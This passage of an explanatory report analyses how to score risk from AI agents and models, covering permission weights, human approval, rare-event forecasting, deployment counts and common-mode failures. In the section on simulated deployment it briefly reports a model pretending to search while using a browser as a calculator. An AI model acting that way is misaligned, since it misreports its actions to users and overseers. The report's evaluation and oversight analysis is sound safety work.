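For action authority, an agent that only reads or advises scores 1, one that creates or modifies content scores 2, and one that can execute full transactions scores 3. An agent is High risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates with full autonomy. It is Low risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension, and otherwise it is Medium. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, with a cut-off of 1.5 between Low and Medium, but it can't change the result because any score above 1 already makes an agent at least Medium, and an agent with only 1s has an average of 1.

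This rule prevents averaging from hiding a dangerous property, but it also groups very different agents together. Liu and colleagues apply ARC to typical examples of seven kinds of agent. An advisory tool that leaves every decision to a human is High risk because it handles regulated data, which puts it in the same tier as a surgical robot. A tool that suggests the next line of code is Medium, and none of the seven is Low. If most of a company's agents are rated High, the tier won't help it decide which ones to audit.

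One of the examples also shows how much a rating depends on the scorer. Liu and colleagues rate a typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, as Medium, with 15 points out of 36. They give it a 1 for action authority, although their rubric assigns a 3 to full transaction authority. A 3 would make the agent High. They acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently, and under their rule one such difference can change the tier.

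Neither score includes a measurement of how often the underlying model misbehaves, so neither is an estimate of risk by itself. An assessor can therefore combine either score with a separate propensity test without counting propensity twice. However, ARC's blast radius already measures how many people an error could affect, so an assessor who multiplied an ARC score by the number of users would count some of them again.

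### Forty harmless tools and one dangerous one

Any score that adds up tools needs to decide how many harmless ones are equivalent to a dangerous one. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose these weights for agents at financial institutions:

| Kind of tool | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 | A company dashboard |
| Reads external data | 1 | A feed of market prices |
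| Writes, reversibly | 2.5 | A tool for drafting documents |
| Writes, irreversibly | 5 | A tool for trades or wire transfers |

They begin with a simple formula that they go on to reject:

R = (impact × autonomy) + sum of tool weights

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm an incorrect output could cause. Autonomy runs from 1, where a human approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.

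A read-only agent with 40 internal tools, an impact of 1 and an autonomy of 2 scores 1 × 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 22. A trading agent with one irreversible tool, an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 3 scores 4 × 3 + 5 = 17. The formula therefore ranks the read-only agent above the trading agent, which can lose money. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj call this the dominance problem. With enough tools, the sum of the tool scores outweighs the rest of the formula, however harmless each tool is.

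Their repair limits the tool total to 20 and then gives it less weight than impact and autonomy:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × min(sum of tool weights, 20)

The highest possible score is 38. Agents at 28.5 or above are in the top risk tier, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest. In the paper's example, a document indexer has 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. The simple formula gives it 32 points, more than the 29 it gives an agent that values loan collateral. The repaired formula ranks them correctly, giving the indexer 9.2 and the collateral agent 15.8.

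The repair works less well for the dashboard reader and the trading agent:

| | Impact × autonomy | Tool weights | Simple score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard reader, 40 tools | 1 × 2 = 2 | 20 | 22 | 9.2 |
| Trading agent, impact 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 | 17 | 9.2 |
| Trading agent, impact 10 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 5 | 35 | 20 |

The first two now tie. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj could fairly object that an impact score of 4 is too low, because their scale gives a 10 to an agent that can write to a trading system without human confirmation. With a 10, the trading agent is clearly ahead under either formula, but its lead comes almost entirely from the impact score, which somebody in the business has to choose. Replacing a dashboard tool with a wire-transfer tool adds only 1.8 points to the repaired score unless that person also raises the impact score.

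The number of tools alone can lift an agent into a higher tier if its score is already near the boundary, although Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj also claim to prove that it never can. An agent with an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 3 scores 14.4 without any tools, and five dashboards would bring it to 15.4, which is in the middle tier. Their claim does hold for an agent with low impact and autonomy, since tools can add at most 8 points.

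AgentRiskBOM avoids the dominance problem by counting only the most dangerous tool, so adding 39 dashboards doesn't change the score. However, this misses the danger of combining tools. Reading private files and sending emails may each be fairly mild, but an agent that can do both can leak the files. A good score would need to account for which tools an agent can use together, which neither a sum nor a maximum does.

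### Do higher scores mean more harm?

None of these scores has been put to the most important test, whether agents with higher scores go on to cause more harm. Dutta and Moharir compared one formula with another. Liu and colleagues used typical profiles rather than real deployments. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents and say that a real institution would need to calibrate the limit of 20 against operational data.

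*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simpler system that gives each of 15 permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all of them scores 31. When experts independently relabelled the permissions, their agreement with the original labels was 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is good evidence that people can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't establish that a top-tier permission is three times as dangerous as a bottom-tier one, as the weights imply.

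*agent-risk* (2026) comes closer to using evidence of harm. To choose which characteristics of agents to assess, it used two language models to check 20 candidates against 23 earlier frameworks and taxonomies and 30 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. This helps to ensure that the characteristics are relevant, but incidents alone can't show which of them predict harm, because that also requires knowing how common each one is among agents that aren't in the database. Suppose 24 of the 30 agents could modify files. This would suggest a link between file access and harm if only 20% of all agents had that access, but not if 80% did.

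A better test would score perhaps 1,000 agents when companies first deploy them, follow them for a year and compare their incidents per million actions. But companies would probably supervise the high-scoring agents more closely, which could prevent incidents and make the scores look useless. A year is also too short to observe rare disasters, so researchers would have to count near misses as well. Until somebody runs such a test, the scores are organised expert judgement. They are reasonable for deciding which agent to examine first, but a score of 70 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 35.

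### The access people grant

Data on how people use agents can at least supply the missing denominators. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers published the tools between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools for perceiving (such as searching a database), reasoning (such as analysing data) and acting (such as sending an email). Action tools grew from 27% of downloads to 65% over that period. Stein also found that the number of MCP servers (packages of related tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

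Software development and other IT work accounted for about 90% of downloads, and most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, so the trend towards action tools is more reliable than any single percentage. A developer may install a package and never run it, and Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool in the package. The data also exclude private tools inside companies.

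Stein also found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. This trend makes permissions harder to score. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency does one thing, so an assessor knows what risk it brings. An agent can use a browser to read the news or to submit a payment, so the browser could be a 1 or a 5 under Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's weights. As agents rely more on browsers, assessors will learn less from a list of tools about what the agents can affect, and will need to know which accounts the browser is logged into.

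Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines agents' actions in a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the company's business customers. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

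That last figure is compatible with Stein's 65% because editing a file counts as an action but people can usually undo it, and because an agent may hold a payment permission for months without using it. An assessor needs data on both permissions, which show what could go wrong, and tool calls, which show how often the agent has the opportunity. Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions, and Anthropic's customers make many more calls than the sample contains.

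Anthropic's figures have their own weaknesses. The company couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Claude also tended to overcount human involvement, so the true share of supervised calls is probably below 73%. Finally, sampling individual calls gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly.

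Individual users may give agents broader access than companies do. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,093 Reddit posts from early 2026 in which people described using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. A language model identified what each writer cared about and whether the agent had delivered it. Writers got what they wanted 77.3% of the time when their posts concerned what the agent could do on its own, but only 44.4% of the time when they concerned what it could access and who controlled that access.

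Ma and colleagues also read 240 excerpts closely and found that some users who valued the agent's independence kept extending its access. One was "getting mine a phone number, and access to a debit card". Such excerpts show that some people do this, but not how many, since Reddit users who post about a new agent are likely to be enthusiasts and one person may have written many posts. They also reveal a gap in Sharkey and colleagues' proposal to audit changes in affordances, which assumes that someone proposes the change to an auditor. A person who gives an agent a debit card at home doesn't ask anybody, and the company that made the model may never find out.

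### How much protection does human approval give?

AgentRiskBOM, ARC and Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's *Recursive Governance* formula all count human approval as a safeguard. In the *Recursive Governance* formula, an agent with an impact of 10 contributes 30 points if nobody reviews its actions and 6 if a person approves each one. If points were proportional to risk, this fivefold reduction would be justified only if reviewers stopped 80% of harmful actions.

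There are reasons to doubt that users review permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some users choose a setting that skips the requests. The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention, because most requests may be safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

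Anthropic also tested human judgement more directly. In *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour where the analysts had to make a judgement, and the analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the agent's preference can't simply have reflected the better option. However, the decisions had more than one reasonable answer, and people might resist more often if an agent proposed something plainly harmful.

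Supervision also changes as people gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argues against rules that require approval for every action. The company sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in that argument, but the interruption data suggest that people who stop approving each step may still be paying attention. The pattern may not hold outside programming, where people can test an agent's work before they use it, because interrupting an agent can't undo an action such as a wire transfer that it has already made.

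Human involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. An assessor who gives every agent with an approval step the same low autonomy score would miss this difference. Operators could measure how well an approval step works by occasionally inserting simulated harmful requests and recording how often reviewers refuse them. If reviewers refused half of these requests, the approval step would halve the risk from such actions, and the autonomy score should fall by no more than half.

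## How many people and tasks a model reaches

Permissions and approval steps limit the harm an agent can do in one task, but the total harm also depends on how many tasks it performs. An error too rare to appear in a developer's tests can happen daily after release if the agent performs enough tasks.

### From a rate to a number of events

If a model behaves harmfully with probability *p* on each task and people give it *n* tasks, the expected number of harmful events is *np*. The chance of at least one is

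1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because each task goes well with probability 1 − p, so all *n* go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour with a rate of one in a million, the formulas give:

| Number of tasks | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a test) | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million (one day of heavy use) | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model shows a behaviour once in a million tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss it. A developer whose model handles ten million tasks a day should still expect it about ten times a day, while a laboratory that gives the same model 1,000 tasks a year would expect it once in 1,000 years. The propensity score is the same in both cases, but the developer has much more reason to worry than the laboratory does.

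When *np* is small, the expected number of events, *np*, is almost equal to the chance of at least one event, so the two are easy to confuse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, treat them as equal for a million queries at a rate of one in a million. The expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one event is only 63%, because some sets of a million queries would produce two or three events and others none.

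The formula for at least one event assumes that tasks are independent, meaning that a failure on one task doesn't make failures on others more likely. The formula for the expected number doesn't need this assumption. If a faulty update made a model fail for many users at once, the average could still be ten failures a day, but all 3,650 of the year's failures might happen on one day. Both formulas also require *p* to be the average rate over the tasks people bring to the model, which may differ from the rate in a test because propensities vary with the setting of use.

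### What a clean test result rules out

A model that passes every test may still have a true failure rate above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. If *n* patients have had no complication and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication rate is about 3/*n*.

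If an AI model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of 3,000 clean tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so one in 1,000 is roughly the upper 95% confidence limit. At ten million tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. It would take about three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one in a million.

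The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn against using it to put an upper limit on the number of future events. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the next 3,000 tasks would produce more than three failures about 35% of the time.

The rule also requires independent trials (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*). An evaluator who writes 30 prompts and rewords each one 100 times has run 3,000 tests, but may have learned little more than 30 tests would show. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that the tests must match the "operational profile", which is what demands users make and how often they make each one. Red-teaming deliberately departs from this profile to find faults.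 It can show that a failure is possible, but the share of red-team prompts that succeed doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter that failure.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn more from each query, since few evaluators can run millions of tests. A model's responses to the same query vary, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it even if no query produces the behaviour on the first attempt. Much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

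The method forecasts how high these probabilities will go as the number of queries grows. For example, in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest might have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 10⁻⁴. Moving from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 then reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries. The top 1 in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the top 1 in 100,000 would have 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

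Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which turns this pattern into a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Fitting *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test gives a line that can be extended to larger numbers of queries. The forecast probabilities can then be used in a version of the earlier formula that allows a different probability for each query, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With enough queries, the probability of at least one success can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed.

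A test of the method on Claude models used queries designed to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

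These results have two limits. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling many full answers to each query takes a lot of compute. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. This can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, and the line will describe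 only the ordinary ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, and this training also improved the forecasts on the WildChat prompts.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make such answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give the same answers. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and produced matching estimates. It requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so most outsiders can't use it on closed models.

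The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order changed after 1,000 attempts per request. After 10,000 attempts, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 64% for Qwen. A ranking based on one attempt per request could therefore mislead a developer whose users will make thousands.

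Another approach is to test the model on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that people had with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last response and had a new model write a replacement. A representative sample of conversations gives common tasks more weight, so the resulting rate is close to the *p* in the formula *np*. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared their forecasts with the rates observed after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5.

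The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. Williams and colleagues forecast that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2. They attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better on most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

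The main forecasts also left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with file attachments and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Those uses may well include many of the highest-stakes tasks. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would still occur 50 times a day.

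Other researchers are trying to estimate rarer events without testing so many prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 queries. They generated prompts artificially and concentrated on those that came closest to producing the behaviour. But the estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and the researchers caution that they don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Multiplying such an estimate by a developer's daily traffic would therefore not give a reliable count of these answers per day.

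### Users, tasks, tokens or hours

All these calculations need a unit for *n*. Zhao notes that an analyst could measure a language model's failures per task, conversation, response, token or hour, and that such measures are not interchangeable. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) Each unit is useful for some purposes and can mislead in others:

| Unit | Useful for | How it can mislead |
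|---|---|---|
| Users | Estimating how many people a model affects directly | One person may ask a question a week while another runs agents all day |
| Conversations | Harms that build up over a long exchange | A conversation may have two messages or 500 |
| Tasks | Choosing a system for a particular job | A task may be fixing a typo or writing a whole program |
| Tokens | Measuring activity across very different products | A wordier model has a lower failure rate per token |
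| Hours of autonomous action | Planning how much supervision agents need | A fast agent can do more in an hour, including more harm |

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Here are invented figures for two coding agents over one month:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Average length of a task | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| Hours of autonomous action | 50,000 | 200,000 |
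| Serious failures | 20 | 10 |
| Failures per million tasks | 20 | 100 |
| Failures per million hours | 400 | 50 |

Agent A fails one-fifth as often as Agent B per task but eight times as often per hour. Agent B's tasks are 40 times longer, so it has more opportunities to fail in each one. Suppose a company has two-hour jobs that it could give to Agent B or split into 40 short tasks each for Agent A. It should expect 100 failures per million jobs with Agent B and 800 with Agent A, so the hourly comparison is the better guide for this company. If the company only has three-minute jobs, neither rate is enough to tell which agent is safer, because Agent B's failures were measured on much longer tasks.

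A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing the numbers of failures, tasks and hours, so that readers can calculate the rate they need. Publishing only the most favorable rate would hide the reversal.

### What developers publish about use

The number of users is the most common public figure, and some legal thresholds are based on it. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, according to Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*. By early December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, according to Rijo's (2026) *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. ChatGPT's weekly totals and Gemini's monthly total aren't comparable,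 because someone who opens an app once a month is a monthly user but not a weekly user in most weeks.

User counts give a rough lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sends at least one message, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would happen at least 1,200 times a week. The true number is probably much higher. Panto, a software company that collects such statistics on its blog, reports 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week for July 2025, or about 26 for each of the 700 million weekly users reported the following month. At that volume, a behaviour at OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 messages would occur almost 13,000 times a day.

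Google also publishes a token count. Rijo reports that developers who build on Google's models were using nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (about 46 trillion a day), up 40% in three months. That would be 46 billion tasks a day if the average task took 1,000 tokens, but only 46 million if it took a million, as a long agent task might. The token count therefore shows that use is growing quickly, but not how many chances there are for something to go wrong.

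These headline figures omit other information an assessor needs. They combine several models, each with its own propensities. They don't show how many hours agents spend acting on their own or what those agents can access. A business that builds a product on a model may serve a million people who don't appear in the developer's user count, and AI decisions can also affect people who never use AI.

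OpenAI publishes more detailed data for researchers, but these have gaps too. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* leaves out some countries and reports kinds of use as shares of messages, which can't replace counts. If health questions fall from 10% to 8% of messages while total messages double, the number of health questions rises by 60%. The usage shares in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* cover only users over 18, so they don't measure use by children, who may be especially vulnerable to some harms.

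Outside evaluators generally can't fill these gaps because real conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment research blog. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 to see whether public data could help. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still low enough for outsiders to make useful estimates of how often a chatbot misbehaves, but they need the developer to provide *n*.

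### Why incident counts need a denominator

Without *n*, a count of incidents can't show whether a system has become safer. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 70% between August 2025 and December 2026. If reported incidents had risen by 50% over the same period, incidents per user would have fallen by about an eighth. But if each user had also sent a quarter fewer messages, incidents per message would have risen by about a sixth.

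The number of reported incidents is roughly *np* multiplied by the share of incidents that people report, which is also unknown. If journalists become more interested in AI and the share rises from 1% to 2%, the count doubles even if the model and its use stay the same. A fall in the count could mean that people have stopped reporting familiar failures. A stable reporting system would make counts easier to compare over time, and occasional checks of random conversations would help estimate how many incidents go unreported.

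Counts of fixed faults can also mislead, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A developer that blocks 100 jailbreaks may therefore reduce harm less than one that fixes a single common error.

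Total harm can rise even when the rate falls. In the ChatGPT example, each user is slightly less likely to be harmed, but 50% more people are harmed. The rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, while the total matters more to a hospital or helpline that has to help the people harmed.

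## Coupling to critical systems and the vulnerability of those affected

Counts of users and tasks leave out the people a model affects indirectly. Suppose a company that processes payments for 40 banks uses a model to block suspicious transfers. The model has one customer, and perhaps a dozen people look at its output. But if it wrongly blocks every transfer on a payday, millions of people might not receive their wages. A recipe app might have five million users, but if it fails, they can find recipes elsewhere.

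The difference is coupling, or how tightly other systems depend on a model's outputs. The idea is much older than modern AI.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and later summarised it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. In a tightly coupled system, steps can't be delayed or reordered, the goal can be reached in only one way, and there are few spare supplies or staff. A loosely coupled system allows delays and substitutes.

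Perrow's other variable is interactive complexity. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't quickly understand. In a linear system, failures follow a sequence that people can recognise. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, because one part's failure brings down others in a way that engineers can follow. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

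A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them separately. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor's core melted. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare. Testing each component by itself wouldn't reveal the risk of such an accident, and neither would testing an AI model without the staff and equipment around it.

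Perrow's entry also gives an example of exposure. In 1984, a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because other conditions were missing, such as a wind blowing towards a crowded neighbourhood that had received no warning.

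Perrow concluded that society should abandon or completely redesign some of the most dangerous systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic. They argue that the only engineering remedy he examined was redundancy, or extra safety devices, which can add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also reduce coupling. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep planes far apart so there is time to correct a mistake before a collision.

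It's also easy to overestimate coupling. Many people feared that computers would fail in a worldwide cascade at the start of 2000, but the failures that occurred were isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, though extensive repairs beforehand had also helped.

### Scoring an AI system's connections

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns Perrow's ideas into a scoring method for AI. The assessor first lists the "targets" the AI can affect. In a chemical plant, the target could be a valve, the flow of fluid through it or the reaction further along the pipe. The assessor should score several of these, because an error that looks trivial at the valve may be dangerous in the reaction.

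Each target gets a rating for coupling and for complexity of interaction, which together give the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderately complex | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The method uses two more criteria to estimate how bad the accident would be and who would suffer. Energy level is the amount of energy the system uses or produces, which is lowest for household appliances and highest for nuclear plants. The knowledge gap is the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. The method predicts little damage, confined to the system's operators and users, when both are low, and catastrophic damage that could reach future generations when both are high.

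Energy is a sensible measure of potential damage for a chemical plant but a poor one for software. The payment model would score "high" for coupling and probably "complex" for interactions, so its accident risk would be "catastrophic". But it uses little energy, so the method could never rate the damage above "medium". Williams and Yampolskiy's own scoring of HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has the same problem. They give its control of life support the lowest damage rating because life support uses little energy and engineers understand it well, yet they separately estimate the maximum damage at $10 billion and four lives. For AI, the amount of money or the essential services that the target controls would be a better measure.

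The maximum damage estimate comes from imagining what a malicious person could do with control of the AI component. Williams and Yampolskiy put it at a few hundred dollars for a robot vacuum cleaner. They then added a footnote showing that they had overlooked a possible harm even for this simple machine. A similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics.

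Assessors using the method also judge whether people could intervene in time, which depends on how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how visible the problem is, how often someone checks, and how easily they can correct it. Two systems with the same connections can leave very different amounts of time to react. An automated trading system can go from apparently normal to disastrous before anyone notices, while a model that drafts next month's staff rota leaves weeks to find an error. Williams and Yampolskiy tried the method on only three cases (the vacuum cleaner, HAL and Microsoft's chatbot Tay), so there is little evidence that different assessors would give the same system similar scores.

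### When many organisations rely on one model

Organisations can fail together even if they have no connection to each other. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables several things at once because they share a component. Ten hospitals that use the same AI model share such a component.

Suppose each of ten hospitals uses a model to decide which emergency patients to treat first. On one day in 100, the model fails and the hospital has to send its ambulances elsewhere. The hospitals could use ten models that fail independently, or one model that fails for all of them on the same day:

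| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospital failures per year | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Days per year with at least one failure | About 35 | 3.65 |
| Days with three or more hospitals failing | About one every 24 years | 3.65 per year |
| Days with all ten failing | Almost never | 3.65 per year |

If every failure does the same harm, the expected harm is identical in both columns, and the shared model gives the region more days without any failures. But suppose the remaining hospitals can absorb patients from at most two failed ones. Failures would exceed that limit about once in 24 years with independent models, but three or four times a year with the shared model, and then there would be nowhere to send any patients. The expected number of failures is still the same, but the shared model's expected harm is higher because each failure does more damage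 when the others happen at the same time.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

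Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. However, random ranking is an unrealistic comparison, since 20 careful human recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect without a shared flaw. For example, many models may get the same question wrong because it is hard.

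Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much diversity can help. They consider *N* AI traders and look at the part of each trade that isn't a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If this part has variance σ² for each trader and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of the average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

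The first term shrinks as the number of traders, *N*, grows, because independent differences between traders cancel out, while the second term stays the same. With a correlation of 0.5, ten traders reduce the variance to 55% of a single trader's, and a thousand reduce it only to 50.05%. With no correlation, ten would reduce it to 10%.

When Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, about half of a single model's variance would not cancel out across models. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. A regulator who counts suppliers could therefore overestimate how diverse a market is.

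Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every AI trader received commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued by 25–30%, pricing errors in markets with only AI traders rose to five to seven times the baseline. The simulation had a single asset, and all the AI traders in each run used the same model, so it shows how such a failure could happen but not how likely it is in a real market.

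*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends the use of one shared algorithm, mainly in hiring. It argues that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who gets them but not how many people are left without one. It also argues that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in many. This second argument applies to the hospitals, since a single repair would fix the model at all ten, but the first doesn't, because one hospital's failure doesn't keep another open. A region with a shared model therefore has a strong reason to spend more on testing it, and to install updates at one or two hospitals before the rest.

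### Two hospitals with the same model

Coupling helps determine whom a failure reaches, but not how badly it harms them. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to prioritise emergency patients, and each receives ten patients an hour. If the model goes offline for eight hours, both hospitals have the same exposure of 80 patients.

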